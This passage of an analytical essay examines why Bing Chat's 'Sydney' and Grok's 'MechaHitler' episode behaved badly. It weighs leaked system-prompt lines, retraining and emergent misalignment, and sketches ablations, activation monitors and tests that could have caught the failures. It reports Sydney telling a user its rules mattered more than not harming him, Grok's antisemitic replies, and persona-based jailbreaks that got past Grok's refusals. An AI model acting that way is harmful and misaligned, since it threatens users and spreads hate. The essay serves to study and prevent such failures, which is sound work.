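The chatbot may not have departed from the Assistant when it defended its rules. Its instructions told it to keep them secret, and a well-behaved assistant would also have refused to reveal them. It went wrong when it told von Hagen that the rules mattered more than not harming him. A measurement along the Assistant Axis might combine the obedient and threatening behaviour and look unremarkable.

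A direction for wounded pride might capture more of this. Thompson described the character as under-appreciated, over-achieving and constantly feeling disrespected. He quoted the Twitter user janus, who suggested that a model this capable would find a submissive character implausible and would see users as equals at best. Such a character might guard its rules, resent corrections and cling to a person who seemed to understand it. Researchers could build the direction in an open model by contrasting replies from a proud, insecure character with replies from a secure one, then check whether activity along it rises when the model processes the published Sydney transcripts. This would measure how the open model represents Sydney's replies, not what happened inside Bing Chat.

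### Attempts to reproduce Sydney, and what they would need

Thompson could not reproduce the behaviour by copying other people's prompts. He had more success when he started a new session, sympathised with Sydney about its rules and asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Over about two hours, it invented a vengeful character called Venom, then others, including one called Fury. Because Thompson had asked for an opposite, Venom shows how easily the chatbot took on a new character but does not reproduce the spontaneous hostility.

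Of the researchers covered here, only Milička and Bednářová ran the leaked instructions on other models. For their corpus, they asked the models only for children's stories, so nobody argued with them. The models followed some of the explicit instructions, such as adding suggestions for the user's next message.

An outsider could now design a closer test, because some developers publish copies of a model from before and after each stage of post-training. A researcher could give each copy the leaked prompt, with and without articles from February 2023, and then send it Roose's questions or tell it that the year is wrong. Roose was responding to Bing's replies, so a second model might have to play the user. If only the early copies became hostile, and mainly when the articles were present, that would support the explanation that thin post-training and search results together caused Bing's behavior.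 Even a clear result would show only that this combination can produce behavior like Sydney's, since the original may have had other causes.

Researchers would need Microsoft's records to find out what happened in February 2023. The logs alone could show whether hostile replies became more common with each turn, if they include the ordinary conversations that nobody posted. They could also show what each search added to the input and whether one of Microsoft's cheaper models wrote some of the replies. Researchers would also need the February weights and the complete prompt to test how the model behaved without the rules that some readers blamed for its aggression. With the weights, they could also measure whether the model was already far from the Assistant persona when Roose's conversation began.

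## Whether the laboratory mechanisms explain Grok

Unlike Microsoft with Bing Chat, xAI says it found the cause of Grok's behavior by experiment. It blamed three old instructions that a software update had added to Grok's input on the night of 7 July 2025. Other observers thought xAI had retrained the model itself to be less "woke". A third possibility is that Grok picked up the extremism in the threads it was answering.

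### How the three causes could combine

Extremist threads can't be the whole explanation, because X had plenty of them before July. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary transcript from a career advice organisation, compares Grok's replies to Polish users on consecutive days. On Monday 7 July Grok stated facts neutrally and did not react to provocative language, but on Tuesday it joined in with obscene abuse of a politician.

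The three instructions don't mention Jews, Nazis or hatred. The one about tone, which Willison reproduces, reads "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." It should produce a friendly reply about gardening when the post is about gardening. Retraining doesn't explain why the private Grok tab seemed to behave normally while the public account did not, unless the two ran different models.

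Together, the explanations account for Grok's behavior better than any one does alone. Grok had instructions to match a thread's tone, the extremism came from the thread, and the model's training determined how readily it complied. Liu and colleagues produced a similar combination in the laboratory. Harmful documents had almost no effect on Gemini's other answers until the researchers told it to continue in the documents' style.

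However, the thread contributed little to the Cindy Steinberg reply. The posts under that name had mocked dead children, but nobody in the surviving exchange had mentioned Jews before Grok commented on the surname. The antisemitic meme must have come from the model, from something it retrieved or from an instruction that the screenshots don't show. The model could well have learned it in training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X.

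80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have been searching X as it wrote, while screenshots of its own worst replies were spreading there. Outsiders don't know exactly how the software worked, but a week later Grok 4 found the surname "MechaHitler" by searching X. Such a feedback loop would explain the afternoon's replies better than it would explain the Steinberg comment, which came early in the day.

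### When the replies changed

The update went live at about 11 PM in California, which is 8 AM in Poland, so Polish users received the obscene replies that morning within hours of it. A new model could have caused an equally sudden change, but only if xAI had switched the account to it that same night, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

80,000 Hours says there was "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly launched a reasoning model over the weekend and that this model wrote the MechaHitler posts. It doesn't describe the evidence. If the claim is true, the new model was still giving neutral answers on Monday, so something other than its launch must have triggered the posts.

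A milder change had begun earlier. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported users' complaints less than nine hours after the update and linked them to xAI's published prompt. In one exchange that Zvi collected, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Wyatt Walls noticed that xAI had also recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results.

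These edits could explain the political tilt, but not Grok's reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood if Know Your Meme's date of 5 July is correct, because the reply would then come a day before the published edit and two days before the update. In that case, either xAI had already made an unpublished change to the prompt or the model itself had already changed. This is the best timing evidence for retraining, but it depends on one date in an encyclopedia entry that is still under review.

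Grok's recovery also fits xAI's account. After the company removed the old instructions, trolls called for MechaHitler's return, and Grok replied that the persona had been a bug, as Engadget reported. If retraining alone had caused the problem, it should have lasted until xAI changed the weights again. But xAI had also rebuilt the system, published a new prompt and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted. Any of these could have made Grok appear to recover. A retrained model can also recover quickly, as Wang and colleagues' repair of GPT-4o showed. The onset is therefore stronger evidence than the recovery that the instructions caused the problem.

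### What an ablation proves

If an investigator removes a line from the input, keeps everything else the same, and the hateful replies stop, the line was needed with that model, those threads and the rest of that input. The invented table below shows the number of hateful replies per 100 from two models answering the same hostile threads.

| | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
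| Model A, used by the public account | 1 | 30 |
| Model B, from another company | 0 | 2 |

xAI's ablations could fill in only the top row. That row would show that the lines raised Model A's count from 1 to 30. The right-hand column would show that replacing Model A with Model B cuts the count from 30 to 2. Both results are correct, because a high rate requires both the lines and a model that reacts strongly to them. There is no single percentage of the blame that belongs to the prompt.

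If Model B had also produced 30 hateful replies with the lines, the choice of model would hardly have mattered. The top row would be the same either way, so testing one model can't show how much the choice of model matters.

xAI stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The company may have meant only that it did not change the weights on 7 July. That is plausible, but the evidence for it would be a record of software releases rather than an ablation. If xAI meant that any model would have reacted this way, it needed to test other models, and it has published no such test.

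Musk later seemed to accept that the model mattered. According to 80,000 Hours, he announced a few hours after Grok returned that xAI was giving up on fixing the problem with a better system prompt, because after several hours of trying, it had been too hard to do so without making Grok left-wing.

An ablation can also miss an instruction that contributed. The eleven added instructions included one that called Grok "maximally based" and another that told it not to worry about offending people. If either alone was enough to produce hateful replies, removing them one at a time would change nothing, and both would appear harmless. xAI blamed only the instruction about offence. Without the company's ablation results, outsiders can't tell whether the "maximally based" line had no effect or duplicated another line's effect.

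xAI tested its repair by rerunning threads in which Grok had already replied badly, and that choice can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 hostile threads each had a 5% chance of getting a hateful reply, and about 50 did. If staff reran those 50 with the instructions still in place, they would expect only two or three hateful replies, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A rerun without the instructions that produces no hateful replies is therefore convincing only if the threads are rerun many times both with and without them. xAI may have done this, but it didn't report it in its own thread.

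### Independent tests of the instructions

A brief search found no published experiment that gave the three lines, or all eleven, to another company's model or to openly released Grok weights, so the table's bottom row remains hypothetical. Zvi doubted that other chatbots would have reacted like Grok to the published line, but he was relying on his experience with them, not on a test.

The New York Times came closest to testing this when it asked Grok political questions under xAI's past prompts. The Decoder reports that the version from 8 July said there were "potentially infinite" genders, while the version from 11 July said there were two. The instructions published on the day of the outburst apparently didn't make even this answer conservative, though xAI edited the prompt that day and it is unclear which text the newspaper used. The newspaper also asked its questions without a hostile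 thread as context.

CNN gave the same request to several chatbots. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* quotes the correspondent as saying that Grok, like the others, recognised the subject as sensitive. Grok still wrote that people should be careful around Jews, whom it called "the ultimate string-pullers". The result suggests that Grok complied more readily than the others, but CNN had explicitly asked for a white nationalist tone. Each product also had its own hidden instructions, so the test can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of those instructions.

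Grok still scored below other chatbots on antisemitism after xAI removed the July instructions. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six chatbots. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports overall scores of 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. This fits the idea that Grok's model was unusually receptive to the July instructions. But recognising antisemitism is a different task from refusing to write it, and Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 by the time of the tests.

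Conversations from real users are harder to interpret. *ShareChat* (2025) compared conversations from five platforms and found toxic language in roughly 11% to 13% of those with Grok and 3% to 4% of those with Perplexity, an AI search service. The difference may only reflect cruder language from Grok's users.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection from Grok's public account, with nearly 1.1 million tweets from threads between March and early October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people reviewed them all. In most of them, either a user had told Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a user's hostile tone. In one example of copied hostility, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok swore back while correctly explaining what heat does to muscle proteins.

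In that reply Grok copied the user's tone but got its facts right, whereas on 8 July it also adopted hateful opinions. One of the insulting replies in the collection dates from March, so Grok could be abusive months before the July update. However, the added instructions were old and may have been in use in March.

The 0.09% rate can't be applied to 8 July. The software flagged no attacks on anyone's identity, although the collection covers the day Grok praised Hitler. The episode is therefore probably missing from the data, or the software failed to recognise it. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them. They also sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours in July, so they would have collected about 400 during the 16-hour episode.

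### The case for retraining

Andreas Schou, an AI researcher, believes that xAI's attempts to make Grok less "woke" caused emergent misalignment. Cooper (2025), a journalist at the American Prospect, explains that developers train chatbots to be kind, truthful and unprejudiced, and argues that training a model in the opposite direction strengthens everything it associates with antisocial behaviour, including cruelty and Nazism. Experts told Cooper that Musk was almost certainly changing Grok's training, its system prompt, or both to make it more right-wing.

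Solomon Messing of New York University also thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. But he was talking about the published line on "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI had not yet revealed the other instructions. The article came out five days after xAI's explanation but doesn't mention it.

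The breadth of Grok's failure supports this theory, because models with emergent misalignment also go wrong on many subjects. Some of the replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts" were false health claims, and training GPT-4o on wrong health answers had made it broadly harmful in OpenAI's experiments. But a model wrote those answers, and Vetter and colleagues found that human-written text has a much weaker effect. People presumably wrote most of the posts xAI could have used.

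Grok's behaviour also depended heavily on who was asking. It praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster in a follow-up reply. It told a Jewish user that it opposed "genocidal" solutions, and it still said that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service. Models with emergent misalignment are inconsistent too, since many of their answers are normal. But they can give harmful answers to neutral questions in a new conversation, whereas Grok's worst replies mostly came when users pushed for them.

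The pseudonymous X user roon, whom Zvi quotes, said that changing a model's politics properly takes thousands of carefully written training examples. Trying to do it with a prompt, he said, produces "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", which he supposed was what had happened to Grok. Unlike Schou, he therefore thinks right-wing training doesn't have to make a model cruel. Zvi also thinks this can be avoided, though he guessed that training had played some part in Grok's behaviour.

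Retraining could have contributed without causing emergent misalignment. Zvi suggests that xAI may have trained Grok very hard to adopt the perspective of its context. Such a model could seem normal in most conversations but react strongly to an instruction to match a hostile thread. This would explain why the behavior began suddenly even though Grok seemed ready to comply. Outsiders lack the training records to confirm this explanation, but it fits more of the evidence than the theory that retraining alone turned Grok into a Nazi.

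### The closest laboratory experiments

Among the experiments that measured activations, Anthropic's graded system prompts are the closest match to Grok, because there too instructions changed the model's character at once. But Anthropic's prompts encouraged or discouraged a trait directly. The prompts used to build activation directions for traits are just as explicit. Some printed by Izawa and colleagues tell the model that it is an evil assistant and should "prioritize cruelty".

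xAI's three lines asked for candour, a matching tone and an engaging style. It is therefore uncertain whether they would have raised the projection on the evil direction by themselves. A researcher could find out by giving an open model friendly and hostile threads, each with and without the lines. If the projection rose only when the lines and a hostile thread appeared together, that would support the combined explanation, at least for that model.

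Persona drift over a long conversation fits Grok's behavior poorly. Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations ran for up to 15 turns, whereas the most common thread length in *GrokSet* was three, and some of Grok's hateful posts were first replies. Users did sometimes overcome Grok's refusals by persisting. 80,000 Hours describes how Grok refused to write about sexual violence against Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, until users made the request hypothetical and gave Grok a character to play. This tactic resembles the persona-based jailbreaks that usually worked on Lu and colleagues' models, so it may have worked without xAI's three lines.

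Measuring Grok's position on the Assistant Axis would probably have shown that it was no longer behaving like an assistant, but not that it had adopted a Nazi persona, because characters as different as an angel and a demon can lie equally far from the Assistant. The same might be true of a rude comedian and MechaHitler. Explaining which character appeared would require looking at the thread and the instructions.

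### What monitoring or testing could have caught

A monitor on the evil direction might have flagged the praise for Hitler before Grok posted it. It might also have caught coded remarks, such as the comment on the surname, that a list of banned words would miss. Nobody has tested such a monitor on Grok. Much of the episode was joking or mocking, so the "provocative" and sarcasm features that OpenAI found in its own models might have activated more strongly than the evil direction.

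A monitor on the Assistant Axis would have raised many false alarms, because people regularly ask Grok to play characters. One user in *@GrokSet*, for example, asked it to translate a statement about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing.

False alarms are a problem for any monitor when bad replies are rare. Suppose Grok writes 100,000 replies on a normal day, of which 100 are hateful, and the monitor catches 95% of hateful replies but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise 1,094 alarms, of which only 95 would be correct. If 5,000 replies became hateful after an update, it would raise 5,700. The monitor would be unreliable for judging single replies on a normal day, but staff would easily notice the increase in alarms.

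A much simpler monitor that counted repeated phrases could also have detected a jump, without access to activations. Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. Messing said that at the very least he would have run a separate model to detect hate speech in the replies. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring after the May incident, but its staff noticed nothing until the morning. Monitoring activations would have helped most where the hateful meaning was coded or the wording kept changing.

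xAI could have caught the fault before release with an even simpler check. The update added eleven instructions that were not supposed to be there, so comparing the full text sent to the model before and after the update would have revealed them. Checking only the prompt file on GitHub would have missed them, because the fault was in the code that assembled the input.

Testing the replies would have shown whether the extra text was dangerous. If the instructions made 5% of replies to hostile threads hateful, a run of 60 such replies would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one:

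$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

At a rate of 0.1%, testers would have had only about a 6% chance of finding one with the same test, and would have needed about 3,000 replies to raise that chance to 95%. Projections might help with such rare failures, because they could rise across many replies even if few were openly hateful. But xAI had plenty of hostile threads to test with, and judging by how often Grok misbehaved on 8 July, a modest number of trial replies would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.
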